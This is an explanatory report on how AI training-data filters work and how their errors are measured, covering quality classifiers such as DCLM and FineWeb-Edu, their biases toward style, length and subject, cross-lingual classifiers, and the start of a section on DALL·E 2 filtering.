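# Quality filtering of AI training data and how the filters are checked

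## What a data filter does and the ways it can be wrong

Data filtering is the step in building an AI system where developers decide which material a model will learn from. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns its abilities from examples. Most of these are web pages, program code, books and forum posts that people wrote for other purposes. Much of this material is spam, duplicated text or broken formatting, and some of it is illegal or dangerous. There is too much for people to read. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the training text for its model Claude Opus 5 contains more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers therefore write or train a procedure, called a *filter*, that keeps or drops each item without a person looking at it.

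The large developers publish only brief descriptions of their filters. Anthropic names deduplication and classification in the system card for Opus 5, and its training summary covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence. OpenAI lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering for the public datasets behind GPT-6 Astra, together with filtering to reduce personal information. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has nearly the same list. These lists don't show how often each technique errs or on what data. Outside researchers have had to study those questions mainly on open datasets.

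### What developers filter

Training happens in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *pretraining* as a stage in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months so that it acquires broad knowledge. These examples are mostly web documents. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set for a particular purpose, such as several thousand questions with good answers. Those answers often come from another model. In *distillation*, developers train a cheaper *student* model to imitate the outputs of a strong *teacher*. Some researchers have succeeded with as few as 1,000 examples, and each bad example matters more in a set that small.

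An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works toward a goal over many steps. An *agent run* (many papers say "trajectory") is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a coding agent has to make a program work with a new release of a library. The agent reproduces the failure, then replaces the outdated function everywhere. A targeted test passes, but the full test suite shows that the change broke something else. The agent undoes its edit and writes a small compatibility wrapper instead, which passes both the targeted test and the full suite.

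A developer can put this run into a student's training data. A model can also condense it into a *lesson*, a few lines of advice: reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the full suite after the targeted test, undo a change that breaks something. A *skill file* is a longer written procedure for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts. The agent reads such guidance before a later task, without changing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Luo and colleagues call all of this "distillation", but *condensing* is a clearer name for producing written advice, since the advice trains no model. In both uses, a filter has to pick the runs. A filter that accepts only runs without a misstep would drop the example above, and according to the survey, such selection can remove the behaviour of noticing and repairing a mistake.

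### Kinds of filter

Filters based on word lists and hand-written rules take the least computation. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes several. One keeps a document only if it contains at least two occurrences of any of eight common English words, including "the", "of" and "with". Another drops a document when too many of its lines or phrases repeat. On a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the common-word rule alone keeps 50.4% of the text and the repetition rule alone keeps 45.3%. RefinedWeb, a recipe that combines rules like these with a check that the page is in English, keeps 13%. DCLM-Baseline adds deduplication and a quality classifier to that recipe and keeps 2.1%.

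A *trained classifier* learns from labelled examples to give each item a score, and the developer sets a *threshold*, the score above which the filter keeps an item. Classifiers can pick up patterns that are hard to write down as rules, which also makes their mistakes harder to foresee.

A *model judge* is a language model that reads an item and scores or accepts it. *QuRating* (2024) treated quality ratings from language models as a way to select text, alongside rules and classifiers. Judges can respond to meaning, but they cost more per item and have biases of their own.

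Agent runs and mathematics often have a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the run reached its goal, like the test suite in the coding example. Using a verifier doesn't require a judgment about quality, but it can detect only the problems its tests cover. With the targeted test alone, the patch that broke something else would have passed.

### Counting the errors

A filter makes a *wrong admission* when it keeps an item it should have dropped, and a *wrong rejection* when it drops an item it should have kept. The usual terms, false positive and false negative, can be confusing because their meanings depend on which outcome a researcher calls positive. In *RARE* (2026), where a model judge removes flawed material for a test of document search, a false positive is a sound item that the judge removed. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), where a filter selects paraphrases for training, a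 false positive is a bad paraphrase that the filter kept.

*Recall* is the share of unwanted items that the filter removes. *Precision* is the share of removed items that were unwanted. The *pass rate* is the share of a given group of items that the filter keeps, and *accuracy* is the share of all items that it correctly keeps or removes.

Take 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 are unwanted, and a filter that removes 95% of the unwanted ones and 3% of the rest.

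| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Good | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| Total | 48,400 | 951,600 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 19,000 out of 48,400, or 39%, so about three of every five documents the filter removes were fine. It leaves 1,000 unwanted documents in the training set. Its accuracy is 97%, but a filter that removed nothing would reach 98%. When unwanted documents are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how many good documents the filter keeps.

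Precision also depends on the pool. If *p* is the share of items that are unwanted, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of good items that the filter removes, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *r* at 95% and *f* at 3%, the same filter has a precision of 89% in a pool where a fifth of the documents are unwanted, but 3% in a pool where one in a thousand is. *DEMUN* (2026) gives a real example of a rare target, pages with music notation in library scans. Of 100,000 pages that its fast first-stage filter flagged, about 1,500 had any notation. That share was still forty times the share in the whole collection, and a second stage then discards the pages without notation. A developer who deleted every flagged document at that precision would lose about 66 good ones for each bad one.

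### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold makes a filter stricter, so it makes fewer wrong admissions and more wrong rejections. Suppose a stricter setting in the million-document pool raises recall from 95% to 99% but removes 10% of the good documents. The filter then leaves 200 unwanted documents instead of 1,000, but it removes 98,000 good documents instead of 29,400.

Whether a filter should discard good items to catch more flawed ones depends on what the data is for. Eight researchers checked the judge in *RARE* on 240 decisions from one of its filtering stages, half of them removals. They found 69 right removals, 51 wrong ones, 8 flawed items that the judge had missed and 112 that it had rightly kept. Within that sample, precision is 57.5% and recall 89.6%. The team accepted the loss of good items because a flawed question would spoil the test they were building. Someone filtering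 scarce expert examples might well prefer to let some flawed items through and keep more of the good ones. Both error rates need reporting in either case, since a filter that removed everything would have perfect recall. *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) calls it "unscientific" to discuss one rate without the other.

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured this trade-off on sixteen open collections of mathematics training problems, some of which contain copies of questions from public tests. Training on those questions inflates a model's test scores, so developers try to remove them. One common filter scores how similar each training problem is to each test question and removes the close matches. Here a high score marks an unwanted problem, so the filter removes everything above the cut-off, and a lower cut-off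 is stricter. Two reviewers labelled pairs of problems without seeing the similarity scores. The figures below come from collections and test questions that Xin had set aside for the final check.

| Rule for removal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 100% | 7% |
| Similarity of 0.95 or more | 82% | 63% |
| Similarity of 0.90 or more | 67% | 88% |
| Similarity of 0.85 or more | 28% | 97% |
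| Similarity of 0.80 or more | 16% | 99% |
| Rules plus a model judge | 98% | 98% |

No cut-off that Xin tried gives 90% on both precision and recall. Loosening the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.98 lowers both, because these filters also remove anything with heavy word overlap, and at 0.98 those are the only removals left. The last row shows that this trade-off applies only within a given kind of evidence. A judge that reads both problems can tell a reworded copy from a different problem on the same template, which a similarity score does poorly. The 98% precision deserves some caution, because it drops to 94% if every pair that the reviewers could not settle counts as an error. Counted the same way, precision on the other part of the data is 81%. Recall covers only pairs that the search had already found, so the table leaves out any copy that every method missed.

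### Errors that fall on one group

If the 29,400 wrong rejections in the million-document example are spread at random across the good documents, the training set shrinks slightly and its mix stays the same. Suppose instead that 50,000 of the good documents are medical abstracts and the filter removes 20% of them. Those abstracts make up 10,000 of the wrong rejections. The other 19,400 come from the remaining 930,000 good documents, which lose only about 2%.

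The numbers in the example's table don't change, and neither do precision, recall and accuracy. But the filter now passes 80% of the medical abstracts and 98% of the other good documents, so the abstracts' share of the good text falls from 5.1% to 4.2%. Developers usually run several filters in a row. Three filters with these pass rates would leave about half of the medical abstracts and 94% of the other good documents.

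This is a *systematic error*, meaning that it affects one kind of item more often than another. Collecting more data does not average it out, because the filter removes a fifth of the new medical abstracts too. Computing pass rates for each group exposes the error, but only if someone has thought to measure that group separately.

### Quality and its stand-ins

Systematic errors arise easily because nobody can measure quality directly. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that "high-quality" has no clear definition for pretraining data. Developers want a model that performs well, but working out how much one document among billions contributes to that would take far more work than the document is worth. So the filter scores a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. A popular proxy is resemblance to a trusted collection such as Wikipedia.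 But no collection contains every kind of good writing, and a classifier built on one is liable to underrate the kinds that are missing.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested what happens when a developer uses such a proxy to filter more strictly. OpenAI had not released the classifier or the data behind its GPT-3 model, so Gao used a similar classifier that separates a curated set of web pages, OpenWebText2, from raw Common Crawl. Gao built training sets by discarding between 41% and 93% of the raw text and trained a model on each. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over thirteen tasks rose and then fell. Every training set was 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of data cannot explain the fall.

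Gao also trained a second classifier to recognise text resembling books, and its results suggested a likely cause. As the filter became stricter, the share of book-like text held roughly steady until about 60% of documents were being discarded, then dropped sharply. The share should have risen if the filter had tracked quality. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Gao reads this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it.

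A quality classifier's score favours text that resembles a trusted collection and differs from ordinary web text, so calling it a measure of resemblance can mislead. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found that strict filtering by such a classifier generally improved models' answers to benchmark questions. With some trusted collections, however, it left models worse at predicting the trusted text itself than models trained on unfiltered data.

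Whether a document is worth removing can also depend on the size of the model and how much it is trained. Mohri and colleagues compared five filtered versions of a small web sample with the unfiltered original. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the original after enough training. The team estimates that, for their whole Common Crawl pool, unfiltered text would overtake text filtered with the RefinedWeb recipe at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly two thousand times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. They expect filtering to stay important wherever computing power is the limiting factor. They measured how well models predict text, so their results don't apply to a developer who removes instructions for making weapons.

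### Evidence from outside the filter

A filter's own scores cannot reveal its mistakes, because the score that causes a wrong rejection also marks that rejection as correct. Training the filter a second time reveals only some of them. *DEMUN* retrains its first-stage filter from a different random starting point and counts how many of 1,507 known music pages the new version misses. This count estimates how many misses are due to randomness in training. Both versions learn from the same examples, so both can miss an unusual kind of notation that those examples lack.

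The number of items a filter removes is also a poor guide to how well it works. In Xin's audit, the 0.80 similarity filter removed 16,067 of about 1.67 million training problems, twelve times as many as the rules with a model judge removed, which a developer might mistake for thoroughness. Xin then drew a sample of 80 problems that each had at least one suspected match among the test questions. Reviewers compared each problem with all of its suspected matches, because a problem wrongly paired with one test question may still be a copy of another. The 0.80 filter removed 59 of the 80 problems, and 52 of those removals were wrong. The rules with a judge removed six, and none was a confirmed mistake, but six removals are too few to establish a low error rate.

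Human labels also contain errors. Xin's two reviewers disagreed on 63 of the 594 pairs in the main sample, about one in ten, and a third reading settled them.

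## Quality classifiers for web text and what they select

The filter that Gao tested is a small example of *classifier-based quality filtering*, which many developers now use to choose web text for pretraining. Like Gao, they score web pages by resemblance to a trusted collection and keep the highest scorers. (Similar classifiers can find toxic text or dangerous knowledge, in which case the developer drops the high scorers instead.)

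### From a trusted set to a score

Nait Saada and colleagues first released their study of the method in October 2025, as *The data-quality illusion*, and revised and retitled it in 2026. Their version of the method works like this:

1. The developer chooses a trusted set. One of theirs, OpenOrca, holds about 3 million examples written by OpenAI's GPT models. Another, KnowledgePile, holds a million scientific papers and blog posts.
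2. A separate model turns each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (384 of them here) that places texts with similar content close together.
3. The developer trains a simple classifier on equal numbers of trusted and crawled documents, labelled only by where they came from.
4. The classifier gives every crawled page a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the page came from the trusted set.
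5. The developer keeps the top fraction *k* of the crawl. Their crawl, RedPajama-V2, has 32 trillion tokens, so even the top 1% comes to about 320 billion.

Nobody judges whether a particular page is good. Randomly sampled web pages serve as the examples of bad text because much of the web is bad, but some of the sampled pages are good, and the classifier learns to give similar pages low scores.

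OpenAI used such a classifier for GPT-3, Meta for LLaMA and Google for PaLM, usually with Wikipedia or books in the trusted set. DCLM-Baseline used a less conventional trusted set. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared four classifiers with different trusted sets by training 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% of a crawl as ranked by each. The score below is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect answers.

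| Trusted set | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction data and ELI5 posts | 41.0 |
| A mix like the one behind GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

The winning set combines instructions and answers, largely written by GPT-4, with popular posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Few editors would rank this text above an encyclopedia. Some of the set's lead probably comes from its similarity to the tasks, since both consist mostly of questions.

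### What the score measures

Suppose a document *x* has probability *T*(*x*) in the trusted set and *C*(*x*) in the crawl. The classifier trains on equal numbers from each, so by Bayes' rule the chance that *x* came from the trusted set is

*s*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) / (*T*(*x*) + *C*(*x*)).

Dividing the top and bottom by *C*(*x*), and writing *r* for the ratio *T*(*x*)/*C*(*x*), gives

*s* = *r* / (1 + *r*).

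The score increases with the ratio *r*, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by *r*. Having unequal numbers of trusted and crawled examples multiplies *r* by a constant, which doesn't change the order. A real classifier only approximates this ranking because its input is an embedding rather than the full text.

Ranking by the ratio can put documents in a different order from ranking by how common they are in the trusted set. Take two kinds of document:

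| | Share of trusted set | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.80 |

A is two and a half times as common as B in the trusted set, but B gets the higher score because it is so rare on the ordinary web. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes every copy of A.

To reproduce the trusted set, a developer would use *importance sampling*, which draws each kind of document from the crawl at a rate proportional to its ratio. A would get a weight of 0.020 × 0.5 = 0.010 and B a weight of 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, which are exactly their shares of the trusted set. A quality classifier with a cut-off instead throws out whatever the trusted set has in common with the rest of the web.

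### Better answers, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on crawls filtered with five trusted sets and many values of *k*. Every filtered crawl had enough text to train on without repeats, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science questions, generally rose as *k* shrank. The exception was a trusted set of mathematical web pages, for which the strictest filtering lowered accuracy, perhaps because the selected text had become too specialised.

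They also measured each model's *loss* on the trusted set, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. With four of the five trusted sets, the loss fell at first and then rose as *k* got smaller. It should have kept falling if stricter filtering brought the training data closer to the trusted set. The loss fell steadily only when the trusted set was ARC-Easy.

If a model had learned its training data perfectly, its loss on the trusted set would be the unpredictability of the trusted text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trusted text to the filtered text, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The first term doesn't depend on the filter, so the rising side of the U suggests that the filtered text is moving away from the trusted text it was supposed to resemble. This interpretation is approximate for small models, which are far from perfect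 learners.

The ratio explains why this happens, and the team checked the explanation by splitting KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models kept improving on the highest-scoring tenth but became much worse on the lowest-scoring tenth. Averaging over all the tenths gives the U-curve. In effect, the filter had discarded the part of KnowledgePile that looked like ordinary web text.

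Leaving that part out seems to improve test scores. The top tenth of KnowledgePile was also the closest to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. Fine-tuning a larger model on it raised ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the same amount of text from KnowledgePile as a whole did not. Models trained on data chosen by importance sampling, which keeps the whole mix, predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection but scored lower on the benchmark.

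Li and colleagues replaced a third of several web datasets with sources that developers usually trust, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and trained billion-parameter models on the results. The average score rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4, an older dataset filtered by rules, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether filtered text can train a better model than the trusted text even when trusted text is plentiful. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated this selection as a new trusted set, large enough to train on directly. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the new set and used it to select the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on this 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained on the new trusted set.

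The team takes this as a reason to filter more instead of paying to enlarge trusted collections, which seems too broad a conclusion. The "trusted set" was web text that had passed a loose filter, and it did worse than web text that had passed a tight one, which is roughly what the main experiment had already found. The comparison did not include training on trillions of tokens of carefully edited writing.

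### A test with shuffled text

If a score really measured quality, what else should be true of it? Nait Saada and colleagues propose a property they call *data-conditioning*. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data itself, after the same amount of training. In symbols,

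*L*(clean, dirty) ≤ *L*(dirty, dirty),

where the first entry is the data the model learned from and the second is the data it is tested on.

A model trained on clean text may do better, even on messy text, than one trained on messy text. A perfect learner would do best by training on the same kind of text it will be tested on, but real training stops early, and a model may learn grammar and facts faster from clean text.

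The team first ran the test on text whose quality they controlled. They shuffled the tokens in a chosen share of web documents to make datasets ranging from intact to fully scrambled. Models trained on less scrambled data mostly did better even on the more scrambled data, with an exception at the fully intact end. The pattern disappeared when they repeated the test on data ranked by a classifier that used OpenOrca as its trusted set. When they divided the crawl into bands by score, the middle bands did better than the bottom 30% and the top 5%.

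The classifier's score doesn't behave like a measure of noise. The team thinks it is closer to a measure of style or subject, which would fit the result, since training on more encyclopedias doesn't make a model much better at predicting forum posts. But physics textbooks would presumably also fail the test if the "dirty" data were restaurant reviews, and most people would still call the textbooks high quality. Failing the test therefore rules out only the meaning of quality in which better text is better for everything.

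Training on shuffled text, the known bad case, can help when intact text is scarce. Mohri and colleagues added shuffled web documents to a small pool of intact ones and trained models on the result over many passes. Models with 330 million parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens, did better with the shuffled documents at every amount except the largest, which was eight times the size of the pool. This may be because shuffling keeps related words on the same page, such as "France" and "Paris" on a page about France.

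The two results are compatible because the set-ups differ. Mohri's models had only a small pool of data to repeat, and the shuffled pages added words they hadn't been trained on. In the data-conditioning test, each shuffled page replaced an intact one. So whether a page is worth keeping depends partly on what the model would otherwise be trained on.

One fault in the score is a bias toward short pages. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them learned to give short pages high scores. Nait Saada and colleagues found this by comparing the lengths of the pages that passed at different values of *k*. Choosing different OpenOrca documents did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when they also chose crawled examples of similar length, so that length no longer distinguished the two groups. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile did not have this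 bias. Length is easy to measure once someone thinks of it, but any accidental difference between a trusted set and a crawl can bias the score in the same way.

### FineWeb-Edu and ratings from a language model

FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset, relies on a large model's ratings instead of a trusted set. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to award points criterion by criterion, and to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

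Running a model of that size over the whole web would cost far too much, so the team trained a small one to predict Llama's ratings from embeddings. They used 410,000 of the pages for training and held back 50,000 to check it. They then scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, their rule-filtered crawl, and kept pages with a rounded score of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

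This classifier predicts a rating rather than a source, so the ratio argument above doesn't apply. But it still relies on a stand-in for quality, in this case Llama's ratings. The team reports an F1 score of 82% on the held-back pages. F1 combines the share of kept pages that had a passing grade from Llama with the share of passing pages that the classifier kept. If Llama overrates some kind of page and the classifier copies the mistake, F1 counts the classifier as correct.

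Filtering FineWeb to produce FineWeb-Edu improved benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, was 33% with FineWeb and 37% with FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%.

The team also grouped samples from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by topic to see how the filter had changed the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu had much more text about education and history and less about business, law, film, travel and property. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better than models trained on FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse at predicting broad web text and social media.

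In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran two popular quality filters, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, over the same snapshot of Common Crawl. About 11.4 million documents got a high rating from at least one classifier, but only 10.1% of those got a high rating from both.

This disagreement suggests that the two classifiers don't measure a single thing called quality. It turned out to be useful to the team at NVIDIA, who combined the DCLM classifier with two of their own, trained on ratings from two other language models. Each classifier sorted pages into twenty equal groups, and a page's final score was the highest group it reached under any of the three, so a page had to do well with only one classifier.

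Combining the three classifiers raised the share of text labelled high quality to 25%, from between 9% and 14% for each classifier alone. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on the larger selection did about as well as those trained on the narrower ones, averaging 59.4% over nine tasks, against 59.0% for the best single classifier. Each classifier had probably been wrongly rejecting a good deal of useful text, since accuracy should have dropped if the extra pages had been mostly junk.

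Su and colleagues then tested the combined score directly, which few developers do. For each of the twenty score groups, they continued training a partly trained model on 50 billion tokens, a third of them from that group. They used the models' average task results to merge the groups into five levels. Six neighbouring groups, holding 46% of the text, went into a single "medium" level.

The team also found that the older, hand-written rules wrongly rejected some text. These rules removed 18% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. When the team exempted highly rated pages from the rules, MMLU accuracy rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, while the average on the other tasks barely changed.

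### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Informative web pages also tend to be tidy, so ordinary scores can't show whether a classifier responds to what a page contains or to how it is written. To separate the two, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, drew 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two classifiers NVIDIA had built for Nemotron-CC.

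| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

Rewriting raised scores by 0.3 or 0.4 points on a five-point scale, enough that between 5% and 7% of pages failed a threshold of 3 in their original form but passed after rewriting. FineWeb-Edu normally keeps about 9% of its source text, so admitting another 6% of pages would change the dataset considerably. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores rose the least on average, but at a threshold of 4 it did worst of the three, admitting about 1% of the rewritten pages.

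Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the comparison for FineWeb-Edu on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Rewriting raised the average score in every subject. The original scores also differed a lot by subject, with science near the top, so any fixed threshold passes a much larger share of pages in some subjects than in others. The researchers point out that this is a problem for anyone who needs a model for a low-scoring subject. They also worry that people who want to plant material in training data could rewrite it to pass the filter.

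The result is strong evidence that style affects the score, but weaker evidence that the newly admitted pages should have been rejected. The content stayed the same only as far as Qwen followed its instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that some rewrites will be inaccurate. The classifiers also read at most 512 tokens, so if a rewrite drops a long menu from the top of a page, they read more of the article.

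Some rewritten pages may deserve a higher score, because clear writing may be easier to learn from. Su and colleagues had a smaller model rewrite their low-scoring pages in Wikipedia style and trained on the results. Average accuracy over nine tasks rose from 52.5% to 54.0%, although accuracy on one of them, MMLU, fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. The team did not check whether the rewrites were faithful. Finding out how many of the 5–7% are mistakes would require training models on both versions of those pages.

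Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz next asked whether the errors came from the small classifier or from the ratings it was trained on. Three human annotators rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model that labelled the original training data. So at least some of the error comes from the training ratings, and a classifier that learned to match them better would reproduce that error more closely.

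The 0.77 figure doesn't measure how much Llama overrates web pages in general, because the researchers didn't sample pages at random. They picked the pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, where a stylistic error is most likely, and sampled evenly from those across Llama's possible ratings. Since most web pages score low, an even sample contains far more high ratings than a random one would, and when ratings are noisy, the high ones tend to be too high. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if Llama didn't generally overrate pages. A random sample would give a usable average and show whether the gap is wide enough to matter near the threshold.

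The benchmark gains in these experiments are real and recur across datasets and teams, and the classifiers do remove a lot of advertising and broken text. But they also select from the remaining text by subject, length and style, in ways that happen to suit tests made of school and exam questions. This makes it hard to regard the score as a measure of quality. A developer can sensibly use it to pick the tenth of the web that will help most on those tests, but would be unwise to conclude that a rejected page was badly written.

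### Classifiers carried across languages

Most of this work concerns English. Many other languages lack enough trusted text to train a classifier, so researchers have tried using one trained on another language. They rely on multilingual embeddings, which put a German sentence near an English one with the same meaning.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic text and used it to filter French text. They then trained models with a billion parameters on the selected text.

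| Filter for French text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Trained on French | 40.9% |
| Trained on other Romance languages | 40.6% |
| Trained on Nordic languages | 41.5% |

The Nordic classifier came first by this measure, but its average rank over the eight tests was slightly worse than the French classifier's. Retraining a classifier on a different random sample of examples could shift French results by 0.8 points, which is more than the Nordic classifier's lead. The safer conclusion is that the borrowed Nordic classifier did about as well as the native French one.

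That is already surprising. Well-informed writing may have something in common across languages that the embeddings capture. Or the classifier may have learned to spot Wikipedia markup and the templates of instruction data, since the trusted sets in every language come from the same few kinds of source. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to rewrite French pages in a different format, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did for English.

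The same team also changed the comparison text, the denominator of the ratio, from random web pages to pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Such pages read fluently but contain little. French accuracy rose from 40.9% to 41.7%. With the same change to a classifier trained on many languages, Spanish accuracy rose from 38.6% to 38.9%. Both gains are small, and the French one is again about as large as the effect of resampling.

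In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and instructed it to preserve even the mistakes. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. Models trained on the data this network selected did about as well as models trained on data from the best existing multilingual filter.

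Filtering by an English idea of quality might strip out local knowledge. The team tested models with 8 billion parameters on CulturalBench, a set of questions about everyday culture in different countries. The model using the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 61.6%, and the multilingual baseline scored 61.4%. A version trained on English text alone scored 59.3%.

They conclude that adapting a classifier adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the embeddings have none. That is a large assumption, given what FineWeb-Edu does to subjects such as travel and entertainment. The overall average also hides big differences between countries. With the adapted classifier, scores were about 7 points below the baseline on the questions for Japan and for France, and 3 or 4 points above it on those for China and Brazil. These differences may be mostly chance, but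 they make it hard to rule out a bias against any one country.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied the FineWeb-Edu recipe to German, using separate ratings for coherence, information value and educational quality, and trained a model to predict each. Separate scores at least let a developer see which proxy for quality is removing a page.

### How strictly to filter

In the DCLM experiments, the strictest filter scored highest. Li and colleagues got an average score of 41.0 from the top 10% of pages, 39.8 from the top 15% and 38.7 from the top 20%. Turki and colleagues got a different result with their multilingual classifier. In French, they scored higher when they kept 15% of the text (42.1%) than when they kept 10% (40.6%). In Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% or 20% and repeating the kept text to make up the difference.

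Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a rule that gives the best *k* for a given amount of computing power. Across several model sizes and trusted sets, they found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. Another group had reported a trend for a related method, but relied partly on extrapolation.

Strict filtering leaves too little text for long training runs. Su and colleagues point out that around 80% of DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu is near-duplicates, which leaves roughly 1 trillion and 0.2 trillion distinct tokens, respectively. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, and earlier research had found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text. The full Nemotron-CC dataset is less strictly filtered and has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens from the web, plus 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text. In a training run of 1 trillion tokens, it about matched DCLM-Baseline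 on MMLU, with 53.0% against 53.4%. The team then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Meta's model of the same size. The two models' other training data also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone.

Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models eventually do best on the unfiltered crawl, but their evidence is weaker for quality classifiers than for rule-based filters. They compared the crawl with the classifier-based DCLM-Baseline recipe on a pool of 670 million tokens. That recipe keeps only about 14 million of them, so the filtered models trained repeatedly on very little text. On larger pools, they compared the crawl only with the rule-based RefinedWeb recipe. In the RefinedWeb comparison, a model with a billion parameters needed about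 one pass over the smallest pool before unfiltered text gave better results, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten over a pool of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

The October 2026 results from Sabolčec and colleagues also show a smaller gain at the larger model size, but the training differed too, so size may not explain the drop. Text chosen by their better classifier beat text filtered only by rules by 2.9 points at 1 billion parameters and by 0.6 at 8 billion. They trained the small models on filtered text from the start, while the large ones had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens of other data and got the filtered text only for the last 63 billion.

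## Filters that remove some groups of people more than others

A filter can change which people appear in the training data, even if its developers were only thinking about the content. OpenAI found this in 2022 with DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from text descriptions. Filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data had also shifted the balance between men and women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company noticed, measured and corrected for the shift.

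### The DALL·E 2 filters

The training data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. For each unwanted category, the team wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred images that did and didn't fit it, and trained an image classifier. They then improved the classifier through *active learning*, in which people label the images most likely to expose its mistakes.

To find harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged, the team set it to flag nearly everything that might be unwanted and had people label the results. Most of those images were harmless, so the labellers also saw fewer disturbing images. Finding the unwanted images that the classifier missed took more work. The team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data to learn which known violent or sexual images those versions tended to miss. They then searched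 the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those too.

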